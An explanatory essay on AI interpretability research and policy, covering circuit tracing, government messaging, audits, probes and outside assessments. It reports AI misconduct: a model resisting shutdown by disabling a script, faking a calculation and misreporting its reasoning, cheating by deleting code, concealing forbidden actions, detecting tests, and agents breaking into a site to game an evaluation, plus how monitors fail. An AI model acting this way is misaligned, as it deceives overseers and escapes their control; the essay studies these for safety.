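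The method is also slow. When it works, a trained researcher may spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, but the experiments take additional time. Anthropic estimates that prompts with only tens of words take a few hours, and notes that modern models write thousands of words of reasoning. If the work grew only in proportion to length, and a 50-word prompt took two hours, 5,000 words would take 200 hours. Each graph also explains only one token of the output.

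The post acknowledges much of this, including that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation and that some of what it reveals may be an artefact of the tools. But it leaves out the method's success rate of about a quarter, which would have been more informative to a lay reader than either warning. Its remarks on safety are also more hopeful than the paper's. The post mentions "new possibilities for auditing AI systems", whereas Lindsey and colleagues warn of "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety. They would be only slightly more confident that a model was safe if an audit with these tools found nothing wrong.

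### "Microscope", "biology" and "thoughts"

Lindsey and colleagues explain that they borrowed from biology because evolution follows simple principles yet produces intricate organisms, much as a simple training procedure produces intricate models. Biologists also learned a great deal by describing what they saw before they had a theory of it. The researchers wanted a tool that makes few assumptions and can reveal things they didn't expect, as it did with the couplet. They were surprised again when they studied how Claude makes up facts, and found that it declines questions by default unless features for familiar names switch the refusal off. When they artificially activated such features for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, Claude claimed he was a chess player.

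The researchers also caution against taking the comparison between features and cells too literally, because a cell is well defined and a feature isn't. The microscope comparison can also mislead, because a biologist looks at the specimen itself, while these researchers mostly look at an imitation they built of the language model and then check their findings against the original.

The post gives no reason for using the word "thoughts". The paper defines "in its head" in a footnote as the computation inside the model, as opposed to text in which it reasons out loud, but the post has no such definition. It puts "thinking" in scare quotes when it describes the search for a rhyme, but elsewhere says, without scare quotes, that Claude "thinks of possible rhyming words in advance".

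The looser wording can affect what readers learn. Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found many of the same features active each time. In its post, the company said this suggested a universal "language of thought". Lindsey and colleagues found that 20 of the 27 features in the shared parts of the diagram were active in all three languages, but only ten of them mattered enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. They also found that the connections favoured English as a default, which someone reading only the post would not learn.

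People had also been arguing about such words elsewhere. Aether Mug's blog essay *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking* recounts a Hacker News forum discussion about human terms for language models. One commenter thought the terms were harmless metaphors for computer scientists but would confuse or mislead the public. Others wanted to invent new verbs, which seems excessive when a short definition, like the one in the paper's footnote, would prevent most of the confusion.

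Journalists used stronger language than Anthropic did. *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025), which Fortune ran on the day of publication, opens by crediting the researchers with a "fundamental breakthrough" in understanding "exactly how" language models work. Anthropic claimed "significant progress" in its post, and "exactly" is hard to reconcile with a method that fails on most prompts.

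In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported on researchers who study language models as biologists might study unfamiliar organisms, and other outlets retold the story. Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, had told the magazine that this was "very much a biological type of analysis" and not like mathematics or physics. He was describing a way of working, but Futurism's headline, *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*, turns it into a description of the AI. TechSpot's headline, *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, keeps it as a comparison, though in the article Jeffrey writes that researchers treat the models "more like alien beings than computer programs".

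### Reading what a model writes

The word "thoughts" causes a more practical problem, because someone who has watched a chatbot display its "thinking" could easily suppose that Anthropic had traced that text. The text is a chain of thought, the steps that a reasoning model writes out before its final answer. It is output, like the answer, and people can read it without access to the model's activations. Circuit tracing examines the computation that produces each token, including the tokens of the chain of thought.

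Both retellings of the magazine article blur the difference between chain-of-thought monitoring and mechanistic interpretability by presenting them together as ways of finding out what a model is doing. Futurism compares the monitoring to listening to a person's "inner monologue", and Jeffrey calls the text "internal scratch pads". "Scratch pad" is a good description, but the text is not internal in the sense that activations are.

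The sum shows that a model can be wrong about how it reached an answer, but it isn't quite an example of a misleading chain of thought. Claude explained the carrying after it had answered, so the explanation can't have helped it reach 95. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model takes in its own words as it writes. If Claude had first written that 6 + 9 makes 15 and that it would carry the 1, those words might well have affected the result. Written reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but it is hard to tell when it does.

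Lindsey and colleagues tested this with calculations that involved either the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out, or the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily compute. In one version of the cosine problem, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4.

| Calculation | What Claude wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | It found the square root of 64 | Features for that calculation |
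| Cosine of 23,423 | It had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423, with the user's answer of 4 | The cosine is 0.8 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, worked backwards from the user's answer |

Claude had no calculator. In the last case, the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude needed a value that would lead to 4. The researchers then varied the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning ended at whatever answer it was given. On the square root problem, it got the right result every time, despite some second-guessing.

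Changing the hint gives convincing evidence that it influenced the answer, without anyone having to look inside the model. The graph also showed how the hint did so, through a division by 5 that appears nowhere in a genuine calculation of a cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8, which supports that account. The graph couldn't explain why Claude attended to the hint, because it doesn't explain how the model directs its attention.

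The calculator case is weaker because it rests on an absence of evidence. The post says that the researchers' techniques "reveal no evidence at all" of a calculation. That is accurate, but the paper adds that Claude may have been doing computations the method can't detect. Lindsey and colleagues also call the test somewhat artificial and note that they had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find. An auditor faced with thousands of ordinary answers wouldn't have that advantage.

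Researchers still find chains of thought useful. Bowen Baker, a research scientist at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that monitoring them had been "pretty wildly successful" at catching models doing bad things, according to Futurism. Jeffrey mentions models that admitted in their notes to cheating, for instance by deleting faulty code instead of fixing it. These findings are compatible with the cosine experiment. If a model writes that it will delete the code, a person can check whether the code is gone, but a monitor learns much less from a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it, because a model can present a number taken from the user as the result of a calculation. A tally of the cheats that monitors have caught also doesn't show how many they missed.

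## What policymakers were told between 2023 and 2026

Governments began hearing about interpretability before anyone had listed Claude's features or traced how it does addition. The people briefing them disagreed about whether anyone understood the models at all. In 2023 an investment firm told British legislators that the black-box problem had been solved. In 2025 the head of Anthropic called the problem urgent, the White House acknowledged it, and a leading research team gave up trying to solve it completely.

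### The claim that the problem was solved

A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's Parliament, collected evidence on large language models between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in AI companies, defended open-source models in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, partly because these models, whose weights anyone can download, free academics from the restrictions of commercial platforms. It also told the committee that advocates of safety rules often bring up the "black box" problem, but that recent advances had resolved it. That autumn, the firm joined other investors, founders and researchers in making the same claim in an open letter to President Biden about his executive order on AI.

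The claim was false, because no one in 2023 could have explained why a commercial chatbot gave a particular answer. By then researchers had explained induction heads, how a tiny network does clock arithmetic, and how a small language model works out which of two people in a sentence to name next. In October 2023, Anthropic published a study of a sparse autoencoder trained on a one-layer language model. Barez and colleagues date the extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024, and even then researchers had no rigorous way to check whether the features were right.

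Letting anyone inspect an open-source model doesn't stop it from being a black box, because it only gives people access to the numbers, and the makers of closed models have always had access to theirs. The firm could have argued instead that open weights help interpretability research, as the outside tests of sparse autoencoders showed. But that would have meant admitting there was still something to research, when the firm's point was that legislators no longer needed to worry about it.

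### The White House plan and AI Forge

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan described the inner workings of frontier systems, the most capable models of the day, as "poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence*, 2025). It fairly summarized the field by adding that technologists know how language models work at a high level but often can't explain a specific output.

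The administration wanted to understand the models so that the military could use more of them. It did not conclude that developers should slow down or submit to inspection. The passage comes under the heading "Accelerate AI Innovation", where the first item listed on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page is the removal of red tape. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Rudner and Toner's brief, the reasoning was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work, so the government should fund breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness.

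The plan gave the job to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, together with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the organisers held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA announced the programme, also called AI Forge, on 1 June, nearly a year after the plan. Universities propose projects, a governing council picks some of them for a "Pitch Day", and the winners get access to large models and computing power.

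Universities were keen, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. In August 2026 the programme's website, owned by GovSignals, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published outcomes. A Department of War press release, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, puts AI Forge at $40 million. Divided equally, that would be about $310,000 for each institution, to cover control and robustness as well as interpretability.

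The research agenda is better than the schedule. DARPA complains that many current methods provide only correlational insight ("this feature mattered"). It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, which are questions on the second and third rungs of the ladder. It also wants software that explains models automatically, but warns that this could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much, a risk illustrated by the heat map of the junco.

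DARPA uses "interpretability" more broadly than most researchers do, to mean the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. One of the five interpretability challenges is to explain failures that build up over many steps "without access to model internals". Another is to check the work of AI systems that do science better than human experts, which is an important problem but mostly separate from interpretability. The organisers seem to recognise this, as the agenda for the second cycle, on the GovSignals site, moves checking scientific results to a new area called AI Assurance. Interpretability now has two tasks, predicting failures early and establishing what caused them. The next schedule is due on 23 October 2026, fifteen months after the plan.

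Besides research grants, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, had asked the government to favour interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses, and to sign agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to test critical systems. The testing agreements seem practical, but the buying preference would be difficult to apply to chatbots because nobody sells a frontier model that people can interpret. A purchasing officer would have to choose a simpler system or rely on the supplier's claim that its model is interpretable.

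### Amodei's essay

Three months before the plan, Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the dangers of AI come from not being able to see inside it. Developers can't predict harmful behaviour from a mechanism they don't understand, so they struggle to rule it out. They also struggle to prove the danger is real. He wrote that nobody had caught a model "red-handed" with deceitful thoughts outside somewhat artificial experiments, so the case for the danger rests on theoretical arguments that some people find thoroughly compelling and others laughable. He thinks this may explain why the debate is so polarised.

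Amodei makes similar arguments about misuse and commerce. A company can find a jailbreak only by trying prompts, but if it could look inside the model, it might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He also says some businesses can't legally use models at all, and gives the example of mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. That example is weaker in Europe, at least, where a lender may be able to satisfy the law by showing how different data would have changed the decision.

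Amodei considered interpretability urgent because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work when they will be central to the economy and national security. He therefore saw a race between progress in interpretability and progress in model intelligence, but not an all-or-nothing one, because every advance in interpretability makes it easier to find problems.

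His hope for winning the race rests on the work on features and circuits, which he describes rather generously. He writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of them were dead, meaning inactive. He also writes that "One year ago we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network" and "today we can". The tracing failed on most prompts.

### The MRI comparison

Amodei's long-term aim is an "MRI for AI", a check-up that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. It would also assess the model's general strengths and weaknesses. He expects such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before release.

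The comparison with a medical scan is helpful because a scan shows things that an interview with the patient wouldn't, and because it makes clear that the tool is for diagnosis. But radiologists know what a tumour looks like because surgeons and pathologists have confirmed a great many scans by examining the tissue. Interpretability researchers have almost no confirmed cases to check their findings against. They mostly practise on faults that colleagues planted. In an Anthropic exercise Amodei describes, several teams found a planted flaw, some of them with interpretability tools. A deceptive tendency that a model developed on its own might look quite different.

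Unlike a tumour, a model might also change because of the scan. If a company kept retraining a model until its scan came back clean, the problem could be gone or could just no longer show, and the company couldn't tell which from the scan alone. It would need at least one test that it never used in training.

### The 2027 goal

Amodei's essay gives two timelines for interpretability. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, it will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI. He also writes that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The first is a forecast about the field and the second is a company's target, so they don't contradict each other, but an official could easily confuse them.

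*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists paper, states that "AI companies project" it could take five to ten years to understand model internals reliably. The source is Amodei's essay, so the paper presents one executive's confident bet as the industry's estimate, and his optimistic remark as a warning about how long everything will take. It then compares this timeline with a forecast of human-level AI by 2027 and concludes that policymakers face a difficult gap. Amodei would probably agree with that conclusion, which is more or less the point of his essay.

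It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic meets its target of finding "most model problems", because nobody can count the problems that no one has found. If the company planted 100 faults and its tools caught 80, that would show only how well the tools find faults of that kind. The tools could also meet the target as written while missing the worst problems, such as deception, if they reliably found bias, flattery and made-up facts.

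In early October 2026, Amodei's 2027 target was three to fifteen months away, depending on whether he meant the start or the end of the year. The state of the field gives little reason to expect that it will be met. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that ordinary testing handles badly, which are the failures Amodei most wants a scan for.

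### What Amodei asked governments to do

Amodei favors a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which of them behaved responsibly. He thinks scanning is too undeveloped for governments to require, since it isn't clear what a law should tell companies to do.

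He also asks for controls on exports of advanced chips to China. If democracies were a year or two ahead, he argues, they could use part of that lead to get interpretability working before building the most powerful systems. If the United States and China reached those systems at the same time, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

The proposal's weak point is its assumption that American companies would use a lead over China to wait. Export controls might create that lead, but nothing in the proposal would make the companies wait, and they also compete with one another. Amodei says that he has long supported export controls for other reasons, and that all of his proposals are good ideas in their own right. That may be so, but it means this part of the argument depends little on interpretability. He also says openly that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into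 a commercial advantage, and he advises competitors who dislike this to invest in it themselves.

### Whether the models are too complicated

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott made the most sweeping objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers in May 2025. They argue that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose overall behaviour depends on too many interactions for anyone to work it out from the parts. A model may take up a terabyte, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would have to leave out nearly all of it, and there is no reason to assume that what remains would still predict the model's behaviour.

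Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the results have been poor for the effort involved. Researchers have spent more than a decade on the problem, with plenty of talent and money, but promising methods from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders have repeatedly disappointed them. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, studying broad patterns of activation that represent concepts like honesty without first identifying all the small parts.

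The argument from complexity is convincing against a complete account of a large model, but much less so against partial ones. Meteorologists can't follow every molecule either, but they forecast better with measurements from weather balloons than with observations from the ground alone. Lindsey and colleagues did not know what most of Claude was doing, but from one small mechanism they correctly predicted that changing an addition feature would change the year in a journal citation.

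The point about poor returns is harder to answer. Defenders can reply that the field was tiny for most of that time and that researchers discovered the failures by testing their own methods. Both are true, but neither shows that the research has produced useful results. The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer also involves reading and changing activations, so the two sides disagree more about how small the parts they study should be than about whether to look inside models.

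### Why a clean scan can't rule out deception

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post that interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote in a personal capacity soon after Amodei's essay, criticised the idea that interpretability offers a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda said he had once held this view himself. He first presented the post as a refutation of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He then reread the essay, found that Amodei had not made so strong a claim, and added a correction and an apology.

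The main difficulty is that finding no sign of deception doesn't show that there is none, a limit that applies to any search with these tools. To rule out deception, a researcher would need something close to a complete account of the model.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025 by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, gives several reasons why such an account still seems far away. Methods that rewrite activations as lists of features leave a significant error, which "shows no signs of going away". Features can be spread across layers as well as across neurons. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may also take over its work. The model's behaviour then barely changes, and the experiment wrongly suggests that the disabled part did nothing.

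Newer models are harder to interpret because there is more to explain. Tracing how a chatbot produces a single answer is already difficult. An agent, a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, writes long chains of thought, uses tools and reacts to the results. Each token is chosen partly by chance and affects everything after it. A tool that explains one token at a time therefore does little to explain why the agent deleted a file an hour later.

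Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several, and that people shouldn't expect high reliability from any layer available now.

### How much an imperfect check is worth

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, gives an optimistic version of this view. He suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, those figures mean missing about a fifth of the times a model uses a concept, which would be serious if one of those involved a plan to deceive someone.

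An incomplete check can still be useful. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are deceptive and a scan catches 90 of them, with no false alarms. The other 910 models pass, and ten of those are deceptive. A model that passes therefore has about a 1.1% chance of being deceptive, down from 10% before the scan.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same models as the scan. Suppose a behavioural test also catches nine deceptive models out of ten. If its misses are unrelated to the scan's, it catches nine of the remaining ten, leaving one deceptive model among 901, a chance of about 0.1%. If it misses exactly the models that the scan missed, the chance stays at 1.1%.

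The best argument for including interpretability among the checks is that when a model recognises a test and changes its answers, the activations that a probe reads don't automatically change too. Researchers can also use interpretability to repair other checks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 became too good at recognising safety tests, Anthropic's researchers altered its activations to suppress that recognition and ran the tests again.

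The example assumes the 90% figure. In practice, nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models to use in measuring how many a scan catches. An official who hears that a model passed three separate checks should ask what each was known to miss, though often no one will know.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the DeepMind team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that seem important for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, using whichever method worked. Nanda (2025) explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

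The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thinks it measured the wrong thing. It improved how accurately a given number of features could rebuild a model's activations, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered. The team learned more from trying the features on practical tasks, where simpler methods usually worked better.

The team now recommends that every project have what it calls a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run today and that stands in for a future goal. For example, if the goal is to discover hidden aims in powerful systems, one group could train a model to have a secret aim and another could try to find it. Success wouldn't prove that the method works on future systems, but failure would be informative. The team admits that researchers can fool themselves with these tests too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes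 "I should lie now" would score very well on an easy test but miss any model that lies without writing this.

The other rule is to try the simplest method first, which the team illustrates with a study of shutdown. Researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro some maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it finished them. The model could find and disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looks like an AI trying to avoid being shut down to preserve itself, the kind of behaviour that people hope to explain by examining a model's internals.

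The researchers first read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused. It had two instructions that it couldn't both follow, and it sometimes prioritised the maths. The researchers tested this explanation by rewording the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, and the model then complied every time. They did this without looking at the model's activations, and the test meant that they didn't have to take the chain of thought on trust.

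As a result, the team no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, a conclusion some of its colleagues may dislike. It now thinks that both kinds of evidence can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to prove an idea wrong. For this reason, it says it doesn't matter that much of its work no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability.

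The change is smaller than it may sound. The team still reads and alters activations, uses sparse autoencoders to look for the unexpected, and considers better methods a high priority. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not want everyone to stop pursuing it. It argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good on practical problems than on reverse-engineering.

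In a comment below the *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* post, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since "most people pivot quietly". He said he had left interpretability off an earlier list of unsolved safety problems because he had doubts about it, and he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He also blamed the approach's dominance on a culture of genius worship around Chris Olah, though the community did publish its negative results, which seems at odds with that explanation.

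### The case for the ambitious goal

Other readers thought the team was giving up too early. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in the same discussion that great discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and might have done something else if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Ngo saw pragmatic interpretability as part of a wider trend towards modest, incremental work on AI safety, and wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up". He later added that he considered pragmatic interpretability much more principled than his other examples of this trend.

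One reply was that most progress is incremental, and that many people sincerely believe such work can greatly reduce the risk. Another commenter said that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI itself, and so had helped to create that risk.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to scoring interpretability methods on practical tasks. It argues that these methods take a lot of resources and must compete with methods that take few and never look inside the model. The work that survives is then "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding", and a researcher who wanted to understand the model would gradually shift to improving a score.

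The main disagreement seems to be over whether to judge ambitious work by the same practical results as everything else, as DeepMind's team wants to do. That is fair if partial understanding brings partial benefits, as it often does. But for ruling out deception, almost all the benefit may come only once the account of the model is complete. An account of half the model is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because the deception could be in the other half. A method on course to produce a complete account could therefore fail practical tests for years.

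After a decade of disappointments, it is reasonable to ask for some sign of whether a method is leading anywhere. One compromise is to judge ambitious work by its predictions instead of by whether it yields useful products. The DeepMind team allows this, since its proxy tasks can test whether an explanation correctly predicts what a model will do. It also concedes that following curiosity has worked very well for Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which explores first and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. But Lindsey's team has early access to new models, so it is more likely than most to come across something interesting.

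### What each message asks for

The messages support different policies. The last row of the table is partly an inference, because Nanda's team was writing for researchers, not governments.

| Message | Regulation | Funding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (Andreessen Horowitz) | The black box is no reason for safety rules | No special need | No reason to wait |
| Poorly understood (White House) | No new duties for developers | Public money for university research | None, since the aim is wider use |
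| Urgent (Amodei) | Companies disclose how they test models, without compulsory scans | Much more from companies and universities | Use a lead over China to let interpretability catch up |
| One tool among several (Nanda's team) | Several kinds of test, none of them sufficient alone | A range of methods, judged by results | No point in waiting for a perfect scan |

The White House and Amodei start from almost the same fact but ask for different things. If nobody understands frontier models, a government can fund research, require disclosure, restrict certain uses or ban the models. Which of these makes sense depends on how dangerous the models are and how long the research will take, and calling the models "black boxes" doesn't establish either. A legislator who knows only that a witness thinks the models are poorly understood can therefore infer little about which policy the witness wants.

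"Urgent" is the message that comes with a deadline, which makes it useful for raising money and for arguing that a delay of a year or two would be worthwhile. The deadline also makes the message fragile. If 2027 passes without a working scan, opponents will be able to say that the delay would have achieved nothing. If Anthropic announces that it has met its goal, officials may treat a scan that finds no problems as permission to go ahead, although a tool that detects most problems can't show that there are none.

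"One tool among several" is the most accurate of the four and the least exciting. Regulators can act on it now by asking for different kinds of evidence and an estimate of what each would miss. It can also support opposite views on delay. People who think the risks are tolerable will see no reason to hold back models for a guarantee that may never come, but those who think a mistake could be catastrophic can see the lack of a foreseeable guarantee as a reason to wait much longer than Amodei suggested.

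## What the field is used for: model audits and scientific discovery

To find out what a safety check misses, a regulator needs to test it on cases where someone already knows the right answer. Researchers can create such cases by planting a fault in a model. Anthropic published the best-known exercise of this kind in March 2025.

### Finding a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which builds on a known weakness in how companies train chatbots. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores a chatbot's answers roughly as human raters would, and the chatbot may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of giving better answers. The researchers invented about fifty such flaws, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, whatever the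 dish. They trained a version of Claude on made-up documents that presented the flaws as real, and then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited some of the flaws left out of that second stage, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a collection of odd habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without being told how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies as a customer would, did not.

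The winners had two advantages over the losers. They could look inside the model, and they could search its training data, which contained documents openly discussing the flaws. The contest can't show how the winners would have done with only one of these, so we can't credit interpretability alone for their win.

In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the answer tested several techniques separately. A sparse autoencoder helped them start from a suspicious reply, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, look up the active features, and find some whose top examples were about flaws in reward models. This was useful because it connected a strange habit to a reason for it without anyone reading the training data. But a simple method that required no access to the model's internals also worked. The model had learned not to reveal the answer when it wrote as the assistant, so the researchers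 had it write the user's side of the conversation, where it revealed much more.

So interpretability was one of several ways to find the answer. Its advantage might be larger in a real case, where no document in the training data would spell out the objective. But it might also be smaller. The features were easy to recognise partly because the model had learned the idea from explicit text, and the features for an objective it had never read about may be harder to recognise.

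Later work has tested automated auditors, which are language models that choose their own tests and draw conclusions about another model. In their survey, Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools give such auditors no clear gain over prompting the audited model and studying its answers. One of the tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The survey also says that what matters most in an auditing method is its recall, meaning the share of real problems it finds, and its performance on real cases. Testing a method on one planted objective can't establish either of these.

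### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have also started to examine the internals of models they are about to release. They publish some of the findings in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models.

The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model often detected when it was being tested. In conversations run by an automated auditor, its output mentioned this about 13% of the time, though it may also have detected tests without mentioning them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representations that seemed to accompany this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some tests but generally remained no worse than in earlier Claude models.

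This intervention is more useful than making a chatbot talk about a bridge. The increase suggests that some of the model's good conduct depended on detecting a possible test, so the ordinary scores made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. However, the researchers could suppress only the recognition they had found. Changing the activations could also have made the model behave worse for unrelated reasons, a general problem with steering. Anthropic released the model, and the experiment mainly changed how much weight a reader should give to the ordinary scores.

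Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that early versions of the model had, on rare occasions, done things they weren't allowed to do and then tried to hide them. Features labelled as concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these incidents. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model knew it was being deceptive, even where its written reasoning didn't make this clear.

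That inference goes further than the evidence. An active feature provides only correlational evidence, and alarming labels need care because "treacherous turns" turned out to cover a website adding advertisements. The finding was still useful because it helped the researchers choose which conversations to examine more closely. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking, and the finding doesn't appear to have determined that decision.

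Outsiders can't repeat either analysis without access to Claude's weights. A company chooses which experiments to run on its own model, which features to report and how to describe them. Outside groups test Claude before release, but mostly by giving it tasks and studying its behaviour. This means readers of a system card have to take the evidence about the model's internals largely on trust, which is awkward because the same company decides whether to release the model.

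### Probes in a product

Probes are the interpretability method most widely used in practice. They read activations that the main model has already computed, so they add very little computation. On the podcast Latent Space, staff of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, discussed probes that add almost no delay and safety filters that check each token while a model is answering.

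The clearest documented case is Google's Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where a few harmful lines may sit among thousands of harmless ones. New designs helped, but the probes also needed more varied training examples. The most cost-effective setup paired a probe with a second language model, which is slower and more expensive but only has to check a fraction of the traffic. According to the paper, these findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

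That is good evidence that probes are practical, though the paper mostly covers tests and doesn't report how many real attacks the probes have caught or missed. Monitoring is also a modest use of interpretability, because a probe's output only needs to correlate reliably with attacks.

Goodfire wants to use probes to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites a July attack as an extreme example: hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. Goodfire reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect the cheating in real time. If the result holds up, it would be very useful to anyone running thousands of agents. But finding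 a signal that accompanies cheating doesn't establish that the model knows it is cheating, as the title suggests.

Every monitor of this kind is prone to what Barez and colleagues call silent failure. A probe that has stopped working on new kinds of input reports nothing, just as a working probe does when there is nothing to report. They recommend tracking such tools on live data, attacking them deliberately, and using behavioural safeguards in case the probes fail.

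### OpenAI and Goodfire

In November 2026 Goodfire got a chance to use its methods inside OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an announcement dated 16 November, introduced four outside assessors: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI said independent reporting could give people "a clearer view" of how companies manage risks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on their task, assessors may see internal resources such as intermediate model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible.

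Goodfire said it would have "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems" and would use its interpretability platform to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. In its announcement, Goodfire emphasised "model forensics", the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, study signals from within models during training and look for problems that conventional monitoring might miss.

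Goodfire has done related work on open models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes the data and code behind them. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced a decline in one model's safety to individual preference examples in its training data, which tell a model which of two answers is better. Goodfire also predicted changes in behaviour before a full training run and tested targeted corrections. OpenAI presumably wants this sort of debugging, but its models and data are private, whereas anyone with enough computing power can check a claim about Ai2's models.

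OpenAI calls all four groups assessors, but Goodfire's job is very different from Apollo's. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, and will publish two reports. If OpenAI removes anything from the reports, Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work goes on. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi is glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work".

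That seems right, and a company that has lost control of its agents should hire contractors who can help it find out why. But work done mainly for OpenAI's engineers gives the public much less than an independent verdict would. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the broader complaint that OpenAI controls much of what the four groups can see and that Goodfire's terms are the vaguest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but critics including thezvi don't think these terms come close to that.

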